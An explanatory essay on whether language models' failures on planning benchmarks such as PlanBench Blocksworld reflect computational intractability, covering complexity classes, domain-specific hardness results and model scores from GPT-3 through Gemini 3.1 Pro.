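# Do language models' planning failures show permanent computational limits?

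## What is a planning failure, and what is an intractable problem?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as deciding which truck should carry which parcel or in what order a robot arm should move a set of parts. For most of the field's history, researchers used classical planners, programs that search a formal description of a problem for a plan. Since 2022 they have given the same problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the early results were poor. Long before that, complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems demand, had shown that planning in general is one of the problems for which nobody knows an efficient method and most experts expect that none exists. Whether this hardness explains the language models' failures, and means that their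 successors will fail too, depends on what a failed test consists of and on what the theorems cover.

### Planning problems and plans

A planning problem has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment. Each action has conditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial state, meets each action's conditions when that action is performed, and ends with the goal satisfied. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a suite of planning tests for language models, represents a problem as ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain (the kinds of fact and action that all problems of one type share), I is the initial state and G is the goal.

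Their best-known domain is Blocksworld. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand moves them one at a time. The hand can take a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. It can set a block down on the table or on another clear block. In one of the PlanBench problems the blue block sits on the orange one, a red and a yellow block stand alone, and the goal is to have orange on blue. Four actions do it:

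1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Put blue down on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on blue.

After the first action, orange is clear, but the hand is full, so it still cannot move orange. Putting blue down has one condition, that the hand holds blue. Its effects are that blue is on the table and clear, the hand is empty, and the list no longer includes the fact that the hand holds blue. All the conditions for the third action now hold.

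A program can check such a plan mechanically. It keeps a list of current facts and looks up the conditions of each action in turn. If any condition is missing from the list, it rejects the plan; otherwise it updates the list and moves on. At the end it compares the list with the goal. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, described VAL, a checker that many researchers still use. They could build it once a planning competition had fixed an agreed meaning for PDDL, the field's problem language. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) wrote a validator and proved, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that it is correct for a fragment of PDDL. Checking a plan this way requires no human judgment, though a little imprecision remains when a program has to translate a model's English into formal actions.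 The PlanBench team count an answer as wrong if their program cannot extract a plan from it.

What counts as a failure depends on the task. In another PlanBench problem, the red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and then put orange on red. This took six actions, but four would have been enough because red was already clear. The plan passed the check. It succeeds as satisficing planning, which accepts any plan that reaches the goal, but fails as optimal planning, which requires a plan that minimizes the number of actions or another measure.

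Replaying a plan shows that it works, but not that it is as short as possible, which can be much harder to prove. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from route-finding. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the map data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on a single machine.

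### How a language model produces a plan

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the step, so it produces a plan one token at a time. This procedure includes no separate list of facts and no search through alternatives, so the network can use only its internal arithmetic or the text it has already written to track where the blocks are.

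The amount of arithmetic a language model does depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) ran a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 17-token inputs. A small algebra puzzle and a request to explain renewable energy took the same number of operations, about 109 billion.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It can use these reasoning tokens to record the state after each move, try a sequence of moves, find a mistake and start again. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the model can apply more computation to a harder problem by writing a longer chain. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated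 problems, in which random strings replaced all the names, than on the same problems with ordinary names, and that it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model may also have tools, such as a classical planner or the means to run a program it has written. Corrêa and colleagues switched tools off, so their results cover only what the models can do in text.

### P, NP and PSPACE

In complexity theory, a "problem" is an infinite family of cases, called instances. The four blocks above are one instance of Blocksworld, which includes any number of blocks in any arrangement. Theorists usually put a problem as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan of at most k actions exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard measure of complexity, which uses t(n), the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any input of size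 n. A problem's complexity is the growth of t(n) for the best possible algorithm. This measure describes the worst case, because it takes the maximum over inputs, and it covers all algorithms, including those nobody has thought of.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that t(n) grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth is much faster. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time.

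NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but can be checked at a glance. PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time, PSPACE contains all of NP, which contains all of P. A planning problem may need little memory but a lot of time. A state with 100 yes-or-no facts fits on one line, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such states, and in some domains even the shortest plan may have to pass through so many of them that it is far too long to serve as a short proof.

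A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into an instance of it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for all of them. For example, Mole explains that a fast method for deciding whether some route visits every station of a subway network exactly once would also give a fast way to decide whether three colors suffice for a given map. "PSPACE-hard" and "PSPACE-complete" are defined the same way for the class PSPACE, which contains NP. Deciding whether a planning problem of the general kind has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

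None of this proves that planning is intractable, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Most hardness results about planning hold on the condition that the classes differ. Few specialists doubt that they do. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 percent in late November 2026.

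A worst-case result is also weak evidence about the cases people meet in practice. Mole's example is Tetris, where certain questions about the best play are NP-hard. The proof builds sequences of pieces that encode logic problems, so it leaves open how hard it is to play well on the random sequences of an actual game. The *Computational Complexity Theory* entry points out that the line between polynomial and exponential is only a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless even though it is polynomial, and one that takes 2 to the power of 0.000001n steps is exponential but usable on most inputs of interest. A finite set of instances has no growth rate, since a program could in principle store all the answers in a table. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks and can be solved in at most 16 actions, so models' failures on them aren't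 explained by how Blocksworld behaves as the number of blocks goes to infinity.

### From failed tests to a permanent limit

The argument from the failures to a permanent limit has four steps:

1. Language models fail planning tests.
2. Planning is intractable.
3. So the failures are the intractability showing itself.
4. So no future system will plan much better.

Sikka and Sikka published a version of this argument about complex tasks in general, and the press drew the final conclusion in strong terms. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, described their paper as claiming to prove a "hard ceiling" that AI agents will never pass.

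The claim that language models fail at planning is empirical. A failure rate is meaningful only with the date and details of the test: the model, the number of reasoning tokens, whether tools were available, and whether the task was satisficing or optimal planning.

A claim that planning is intractable requires a mathematical proof for the family of problems being tested. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, but that does not mean every domain is. A general planner must handle every possible domain, including contrived ones, whereas Blocksworld is a single domain with a great deal of helpful structure. A proof that finding the shortest plan is hard does not show that finding a plan of any length is hard.

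The inference that intractability causes planning failures needs a different sort of evidence, and is the weakest part of the argument. If hardness caused the failures, they should be concentrated on problems that require a lot of computation by any method. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 problems to several models and to classical planners. LAMA, a standard classical planner, solved 204 of them, with at most half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. GPT-3.5 solved none. Hardness cannot explain GPT-3.5's failures on at least those 204 problems, because an ordinary computer had enough time and memory to solve them. Changing the names gives another test, since a classical planner needs the same amount of computation whatever a problem's actions are called. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 problems under their usual names and none of the obfuscated versions, so something other than the difficulty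 of the search made the difference.

Even if hardness causes some failures, the forecast about future systems needs more evidence. One argument for it is that if the computation a problem requires doubles with every added object, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more objects, so even heavy spending on hardware would help little. But the growth rate depends on the algorithm. If a better method reduces the growth to 10 percent per object, the same speedup allows about 72 more. A worst-case theorem doesn't show that present systems are already close to the best possible algorithm on the instances that matter, or that plans somewhat longer than the shortest would be useless, and the forecast needs evidence of both.

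### Where a limit can hold

Much of the confusion comes from the word "limit", which can apply to one model, a training method, an architecture, or every algorithm.

A limit of one model may disappear in its successor. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, and GPT-5 solved 205. Further training of the same model can also remove such a limit. *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of seven reasoning tasks that planning requires, reports that a model of 8 billion parameters (small by the standards of the time) matched much larger ones after training on those tasks.

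Limits of a training method are harder to recognize, because every model trained that way has the same weakness. According to Corrêa and colleagues, earlier studies had found that models still planned poorly after being fine-tuned or prompted to reason step by step, so it was reasonable to suspect a more fundamental limit. Then GPT-5 solved ten times as many of the problems as GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think this improvement probably came from training aimed at reasoning. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, since the two models differ in other ways too, but it shows that not all language models had the weakness.

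An architecture can impose a limit that no training removes. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, so it cannot do some computations if it must answer immediately. Theorists can prove such limits, but the proofs apply only to the system they describe. A transformer that first writes ten thousand reasoning tokens, or passes the problem to a classical planner, is a different system that can perform more steps.

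A computational barrier limits every algorithm that has the given resources, whatever its training or design. If P differs from NP, no system can solve all instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, including classical planners, today's language models and future AI. The same very probably applies to people. Mole notes that extending the limit from abstract machines to brains rests on the assumption that no physical system has an exponential speed advantage over abstract machines, and that quantum mechanics is the only likely source of exceptions. Failures at the other three levels are learned weaknesses if different training, more reasoning steps or a tool can remove them without changing the problem. We can't tell from a test score alone which kind of failure occurred. We also need to know how hard the tested problem is for the best available algorithm.

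## How hard are the planning problems on which language models are tested?

People who call planning intractable usually rely on a theorem about planning problems in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete when the problem is written in propositional STRIPS, a simple notation for planning problems. Tests of language models mostly use a few much narrower domains, and in many of those a short program can find a plan almost at once.

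### The general theorem

A propositional STRIPS problem has a finite number of facts, which Bylander calls conditions, and an action can require some conditions to be true and others to be false. In Bylander's encoding of Blocksworld, b blocks give b² + b conditions, such as "A is on B" or "C is clear", and b³ − b² actions, one for each way of moving a block from one place to another. Five blocks therefore give 30 conditions and 100 actions.

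Bylander had to prove both halves of PSPACE-completeness, the memory bound and the translation from every other problem in the class.

The memory bound is surprising at first, because plans can be extremely long. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states. Any plan that revisits a state can be shortened by cutting out the detour, so if a plan exists, one exists with fewer than 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm can determine whether there is such a plan without storing it. To check whether state T is reachable from state S in at most N steps, it tries every possible halfway state M, one at a time, checking whether M is reachable from S in half the steps and T from M in the other half. It handles these smaller checks the same way, with new halfway states, until only single steps remain. Starting from 2ⁿ, that takes n halvings, so the algorithm stores only about n states at once, each taking n bits. For the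 30 conditions of a five-block problem, this comes to about 900 bits. The algorithm repeats many of the same checks, so its running time is enormous, but membership in PSPACE depends only on memory.

For the other half of the proof, Bylander turned an arbitrary computation by a Turing machine into a planning problem. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The conditions in the planning problem record the symbol on each square of the tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Three actions reproduce each step of the machine: one collects the information about the current square, one replaces the symbol, and one moves the head. The goal is a single condition, "accept", which an action can make true only if the machine has stopped in an accepting state. A plan therefore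 exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

Planning is hard in this construction even though no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, because a set of these actions can amount to the instructions of a program. The general problem is harder still if the description may also use variables. Planning can still be hard when the rules are fixed, as they are in Blocksworld, but we can no longer use the general theorem to determine how hard it is, so each domain needs its own analysis.

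Bylander also worked out which restrictions make planning easier. If actions can only make conditions true, never false, each useful step adds at least one true condition, so no plan has to be longer than the number of conditions. The problem then drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. It remains hard because a condition that one action makes true may block another action that requires it to be false. Any one of three restrictions brings the problem down to polynomial time:

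- Actions have no preconditions.
- Each action has at most one precondition, and the number of goals stays below a fixed bound.
- Each action changes only one condition, and its preconditions never require anything to be false.

Under the restriction that each action changes only one condition, any plan can be rearranged so that it first makes conditions true and then makes conditions false, so an algorithm only has to find a suitable state between these two phases. Bylander pointed out that a slightly modified version of Blocksworld fits this pattern, and that the state in between is the one where all the blocks are unstacked.

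In the general problem, finding any plan and finding a shortest plan are both PSPACE-complete. Under the restrictions, finding a shortest plan can be harder than finding any plan. It is NP-hard even if every action requires only one condition to be true and makes only one other condition true. A single step may help with several goals, and it is difficult to choose the smallest set of steps that achieves all of them. The same difficulty arises in most of the domains below.

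Random planning problems can be far easier than the worst case. In a later study, Bylander found that most instances in a certain random model are easy to solve. In *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, Helmert (2006) describes a simple program that handles the vast majority of cases. If there is an unmet goal that no action can achieve, the program reports that there is no plan. Otherwise, it keeps taking any action that increases the number of satisfied goals until no such action is left. Helmert considers this method useless for any interesting application. Results on random problems are as uninformative about Blocksworld or parcel delivery as worst-case results, so he and others analyzed the test domains one by one.

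### Finding a plan in Blocksworld

Gupta and Nau (1992) settled the main questions about Blocksworld in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. In their version, the table has room for every block, and a single move puts a clear block on the table or on another clear block. One such move corresponds to two actions in PlanBench, which treats lifting a block and setting it down as separate actions.

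You can solve every solvable instance by putting all the blocks on the table one by one, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. The top block of a tower can always go to the table, and once every block is on the table by itself, each one is free to move when its turn comes. No block moves more than twice, so a plan for m blocks has at most 2m moves, and a program can write it in time proportional to the size of the problem. With five blocks, at least one starts on the table and at least one ends there, so the method needs at most four moves down and four moves up, or 16 PlanBench actions.

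The method can solve problems far larger than any used to test language models. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux showed that several refinements of it also run in time linear in the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second on 1990s computers. The plans were never more than twice as long as the shortest, and on average the ratio was well below two. Finding any plan in Blocksworld, rather than the shortest, is therefore computationally easy, and a system that cannot do so for five blocks has not reached a computational limit.

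### Deadlocks and shortest plans

Finding a shortest plan is much harder, and four blocks are enough to show where the trouble starts. Suppose that A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A cannot go to D, because C is in the way, and C cannot go to B, because A is in the way. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. One of the two blocks has to wait on the table:

1. Move A to the table.
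2. Move C from D onto B.
3. Move A from the table onto D.

Both A and C have to move at least once, and whichever moves first cannot go straight to its final place, so every plan needs at least three moves. Unstacking everything first takes four moves, with A and C going to the table before A goes onto D and C onto B. The extra move is putting C on the table, when it could have gone directly onto B.

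A deadlock is a ring of any number of blocks in which each block must end up above something that now lies underneath the next block in the ring. A single block can form a deadlock with itself if it already sits above a block that belongs somewhere beneath it in the goal, but something between or below them has to change. The upper block must then be moved aside and later put back above the other.

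Gupta and Nau derived an exact formula for the length of a shortest plan. Let m be the number of blocks and q the number that are already in their final positions, with everything beneath them also in place. The other m − q blocks must each move at least once. A shortest plan has m − q + r moves, where r is the smallest number of extra stops on the table that breaks all the deadlocks. In the four-block example, m is 4, q is 2 and r is 1, which gives three moves. Counting m and q is easy, so the difficulty lies in finding r.

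Researchers had not expected deadlocks to be the source of the difficulty. Blocksworld was famous largely for a different problem, in which achieving one goal undoes another. In the best-known case, the Sussman anomaly, C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If a planner first puts A on B, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it first puts B on C, it has to take B off again to reach A. But the planner can find the shortest plan with a simple rule, which is to move a block whenever it can go straight to its final place. C goes to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. Gupta and Nau proved that this rule always produces a shortest plan, in polynomial time, when there are no deadlocks.

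A single deadlock adds one move to a plan, and it is easy to see which blocks could be moved to break it. When many deadlocks share blocks, putting one block on the table may break several at once, so the choice of blocks matters. Gupta and Nau give an example, with 13 blocks in four towers and six deadlocks, in which choosing the block that breaks the most deadlocks makes the plan longer than necessary. Putting block j on the table breaks three deadlocks, while a, d and g would each break only two. But a, d and g also each form a deadlock with themselves, which can be broken only by putting that block on the table. All three must therefore go there anyway, and moving them also breaks the deadlocks that involve j. The best plan has 15 moves, while every plan that puts j on the table has at least 16.

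Gupta and Nau proved that no fast method can avoid such mistakes in general, unless P equals NP. They showed that towers of blocks can represent any network of one-way links. Each point in the network becomes a tower, and each link from a point v to a point w becomes a block high up in v's tower that belongs on a block low down in w's tower. A loop of links then becomes a deadlock. Moving a block to the table breaks every deadlock it is part of, just as deleting a link breaks every loop that runs through it. So the smallest number of extra moves equals the smallest number of links one must delete to remove every loop. Finding that number is a standard NP-hard problem called feedback arc set.

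Finding a shortest plan is hard in the worst case, but the difficulty is mild in practice. A program can quickly find a plan at most twice the shortest length, although Helmert reports Selman's proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the shortest length unless P equals NP. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks. Their *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) examines how hard and easy instances are distributed, which the worst-case theorem does not settle. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so an ordinary computer can find a shortest plan for any PlanBench problem by searching them all.

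### Other test domains

Researchers have also tested language models on old puzzles and on domains from the International Planning Competitions, contests between planning programs that began in 1998. The table gives the worst-case computational complexity of each as the instances grow.

| Domain | Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan | Length of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, m blocks | Linear time | NP-hard | At most 2m moves |
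| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | A simple rule gives every move | The same rule gives the shortest plan | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Sliding tiles, n × n board | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Grows at most as n³ |
| Sokoban | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Can be exponential |
| River crossing, n matching pairs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial |
| Logistics, Depots, Zenotravel | Polynomial time | NP-hard, but easy to get within a fixed multiple | Polynomial |
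| Driverlog, Grid, Rovers | Polynomial time | NP-hard, even to get within any fixed multiple | Polynomial |
| Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel) | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Airport | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Can be exponential |

In a sliding-tile puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order in an n-by-n frame with one empty space. A program can quickly check whether an arrangement is solvable and, if it is, put the tiles in place row by row. There are about n² tiles, each has to travel at most about 2n squares, and moving a tile one square takes at most a fixed number of slides, so the total number of slides grows no faster than n³. Finding the shortest solution, however, is NP-hard, according to a proof by Ratner and Warmuth that Bylander cites.

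Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes through a warehouse to marked squares. The worker can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban has no safe fallback like the one in Blocksworld, where every block can always be moved to the table. Joseph Culberson proved in the late 1990s that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete. His result shows that a domain with a few fixed rules can be as hard as planning in general, because the layout of the warehouse can encode a computation.

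In the usual river-crossing puzzle, n pairs (often actors and their agents) must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The pairs are interchangeable, so a planner needs to track only how many pairs are together on each bank and how many are split each way. This gives at most 2(n + 1)³ states, including the boat's position, and a program can search them all for a shortest plan. The puzzle is harder when an arbitrary list specifies which passengers must not be left together. Even planning the first trip then requires finding a group that fits in the boat and leaves no forbidden pair behind, which is NP-hard.

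Helmert used a similar counting argument for Schedule, a competition domain in which machines drill, paint and polish a set of objects. Because the objects fall into a fixed number of kinds, an algorithm can find a shortest plan in polynomial time. But there are so many kinds that his first estimate of the running time grows as n to the power 614,400.

About half the domains in the first four competitions were variants of transport or route planning. In Logistics, for example, trucks carry parcels within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. Finding a plan of any length is easy, because a planner can deliver the parcels one at a time. Helmert's *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006) shows that handling one goal at a time also works for Depots, Driverlog, Rovers and Zenotravel, and that shortest plans in these domains are only polynomially long. To minimize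 moves, however, a planner must find the best order for a vehicle's stops, which is NP-hard even for a Logistics problem with a single vehicle.

Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty of finding shortest plans to actions that serve one goal and also make another easier. They give the example of John, who wants bread and milk and lives two miles from both the bakery and the dairy, which are a mile apart. Two separate trips total eight miles, while a round trip through both shops is five. The saving is obvious with two errands, but with many errands and overlapping savings, it becomes hard to tell which combination is best. The same thing happens in Blocksworld when putting a block on the table for a while breaks several deadlocks at once. Helmert found that overlapping benefits of this kind make it hard, in some domains, to guarantee even a plan within a fixed multiple of the shortest length.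 One such domain is Rovers, in which vehicles collect samples and images on another planet.

Limiting fuel makes it harder to find a delivery plan. A truck with unlimited fuel can follow any delivery schedule, however wasteful, but when fuel is limited only economical schedules succeed, so finding any plan becomes much like finding a shortest one. Helmert proved that no transport domain with restricted fuel in the families he studied has a polynomial-time planner unless P equals NP. This matters when interpreting test results, because two tasks that both look like parcel delivery can belong to different complexity classes because of one line in the rules.

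Airport is a realistic domain that is as hard as the general planning problem. Aircraft taxi along track segments to a runway or parking position, and safety rules forbid two aircraft from occupying certain neighboring segments at once. Some of the competition problems use real data from Munich Airport. Helmert proved that the domain is PSPACE-complete by translating a puzzle about sliding tokens on a network into airport traffic. The proof needs taxiway networks that encode logical formulas, so it does not show whether the traffic at Munich is hard to plan.

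### Hard decisions and long answers

Planning can take a lot of computation because it is hard to find out whether a plan exists, or because the plan is long. Often both are true, but the Tower of Hanoi takes a lot of computation only because its plan is long. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

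In the Tower of Hanoi, the largest disk can't move until the n − 1 others are all on the spare peg, which means solving the puzzle for n − 1 disks. Those disks must then move again, onto the largest disk. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, and since a single disk takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need more than a million. No planner can solve the puzzle in fewer moves, but it can find the moves without searching. On every odd-numbered move, it moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going round in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The number of disks determines which direction leads to the desired peg.

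Deciding whether a plan of at most k moves exists is easier still, because one only has to compare k with 2ⁿ − 1. Gupta and Nau encountered this distinction between deciding whether a plan exists and writing it down when they studied a version of Blocksworld with blocks of different sizes and a table that holds a limited number of towers. With room for three towers, that version contains the Tower of Hanoi, so the shortest plans for some of its problems are exponentially long. They noted that this does not prove that the yes-or-no question lies outside NP, because it may be possible to find a plan's length without writing the plan down.

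Assembly, a competition domain about building objects from parts, is another domain where it is easy to decide whether a plan exists but the plans can be very long. Some parts are needed only temporarily and must be removed before the object is complete. In the corrected version that Helmert analyzed, every problem has a plan, but he constructed a series of problems whose shortest plans grow in length at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, which increase by about 62 percent from one to the next.

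The card game FreeCell is the opposite case. The player moves cards between piles and a few free spaces until all of them are sorted by suit. Helmert showed that when the deck can be any size, every solvable deal has a solution of polynomial length, but deciding whether a given deal is solvable is NP-complete. His proof uses deals in which the player can free certain cards only by choosing values that satisfy a logical formula.

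Deciding whether a plan exists can be hard even when the planner has no choices to make. Helmert also constructed Airport problems in which at most one action is possible at any time, so the planner has no search to do and can only follow a single sequence of moves. It is still PSPACE-complete to decide whether this sequence reaches the goal, because it can be exponentially long and may carry out an arbitrary computation. The sequence in the Tower of Hanoi is also exponentially long, but a formula gives its length, a rule gives each step, and its final position is known in advance.

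Failure rates can rise on longer puzzles for different reasons. As the number of boxes in Sokoban or cards in FreeCell grows, a planner may face a harder search. In the Tower of Hanoi, adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves but barely changes the work of choosing each one. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, and a program of a few lines can produce them all without trying alternatives, so neither NP-hardness nor PSPACE-hardness can explain why a system gets one of them wrong.

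## Did the failures on Blocksworld last as models improved?

The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench are computationally easy, yet in 2023 the best language model tested solved only about a third of them. By late 2024 a reasoning model solved nearly all of them, and by 2026 the strongest models matched the best classical planners on a new set of problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Failures on renamed problems and unsolvable problems took longer to decline.

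### The first scores

The main PlanBench test has 600 Blocksworld problems. The prompt describes the four actions and their conditions in English, usually shows one solved example, and then states a new problem. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports results for several generations of OpenAI's models. With one example, GPT-3 solved 6 problems, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. GPT-4 did about as well without an example (210) or when it was told to write down the state before each action (214). It solved only 106 when the problems were in PDDL instead of English.

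These problems are not difficult for people or for planning programs. The same researchers gave 50 volunteers one problem each. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the volunteers had not been asked for the shortest plan. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

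Valmeekam and colleagues also graded GPT-4's plans by looser rules. Under the loosest, an action works even if its preconditions aren't met, and no action can make a true fact false. A plan passes if every goal fact is either true at the start or produced by some action in the plan. For example, if the goal is to have the orange block on the blue block, any plan that includes stacking orange on blue passes. About 39 percent of GPT-4's plans still failed, because they left out an action that can be identified from the goal without any search.

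### What renaming changes

PlanBench also has disguised versions of Blocksworld. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on the table has the property "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". (This is not the competition domain called Mystery, which has fuel-limited deliveries.) Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Without an example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems in Mystery Blocksworld and none with random strings. With an example, it solved 26 and 12.

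Complexity cannot explain this drop. A program that can solve ordinary Blocksworld only has to change "attack" back into "pick up", and so on, solve the problem as before, and translate the plan back into the disguised names. The translation takes time proportional to the length of the text. Every state, action and plan in one version has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the shortest plans have the same length. If a system solves a problem under one set of names but fails under another, the cause must be something about the system.

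A program can solve a disguised five-block problem without a translation table. Five blocks have only 866 possible states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, and the program can search them all without knowing what any of the names mean. Planning in arbitrary domains is PSPACE-complete, but that doesn't make problems this small intractable, even for a model that doesn't recognize Blocksworld. A translation table also didn't help GPT-4 much. When Valmeekam and colleagues put one in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 10 percent of the disguised problems.

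In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 27 of the problems with their ordinary names and 16 with all the names replaced, and its score fairly steadily fell in between. With only 40 problems the size of the effect is uncertain, but the problems and their shortest plans were the same each time. Qwen's failures in another domain, Logistics, didn't depend on difficulty either, since it solved almost none of the problems whether their shortest plans were long or short.

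The renaming argument applies only to the extra failures that appear after renaming. It doesn't rule out hardness as the cause of GPT-4's 390 failures under ordinary names, but a simple method solves every one of those problems in a few steps.

### o1-preview in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems (97.8 percent). The best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 376. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 317 problems (52.8 percent). No earlier model had reached 5 percent there with the plain prompts, although GPT-4 had reached 9 percent when told to write down the state before each action. When the names were random strings, o1-preview solved 224 problems (37.3 percent). That test also used a new prompt format, with the problems in PDDL, so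 the names may not account for all of the drop from the Mystery score.

This result removed much of the support for a permanent limit on small Blocksworld problems, but it left open whether the improvement extended to larger ones. The same team wrote 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks still solves these problems, and takes at most 76 actions with 20 blocks. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped the number of reasoning tokens, because the number the model used stopped rising as problems got longer. If so, the cap may have lowered the scores.

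They also tested whether the model could recognize an impossible task. They took 100 solvable problems and added a requirement to each goal that made it impossible to satisfy. For example, a goal might require A to be on B and B to be on A. o1-preview called 27 of these problems unsolvable. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it wrote a full plan that could not work. On problems with random strings, it recognized only 16 percent of the impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible.

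Proving that no plan exists can be very hard in general, but in Blocksworld a program only has to check that the goal describes a possible set of towers. No block may rest on two others or have two others directly on top of it, and no chain of blocks may loop back on itself. Checking this takes one pass through the goal, so computational hardness does not explain o1-preview's failures on impossible problems either.

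*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a fuller evaluation by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), added other domains. o1-preview solved 94 percent of 200 Logistics problems, but only 52 percent after the researchers disguised the names. It solved 12.7 percent of 55 small Sokoban puzzles with one to four boxes, and Llama 3.1 405B solved none.

### The 360 problems of Corrêa and colleagues

PlanBench had become so easy that it no longer distinguished the best models, and its problems had been public for years, so models might have seen them in training. Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Their Blocksworld problems have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some of the plans have more than a thousand steps. The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. Each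 model had one attempt at each problem, and a plan of any length counted if the program VAL found it valid.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
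| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

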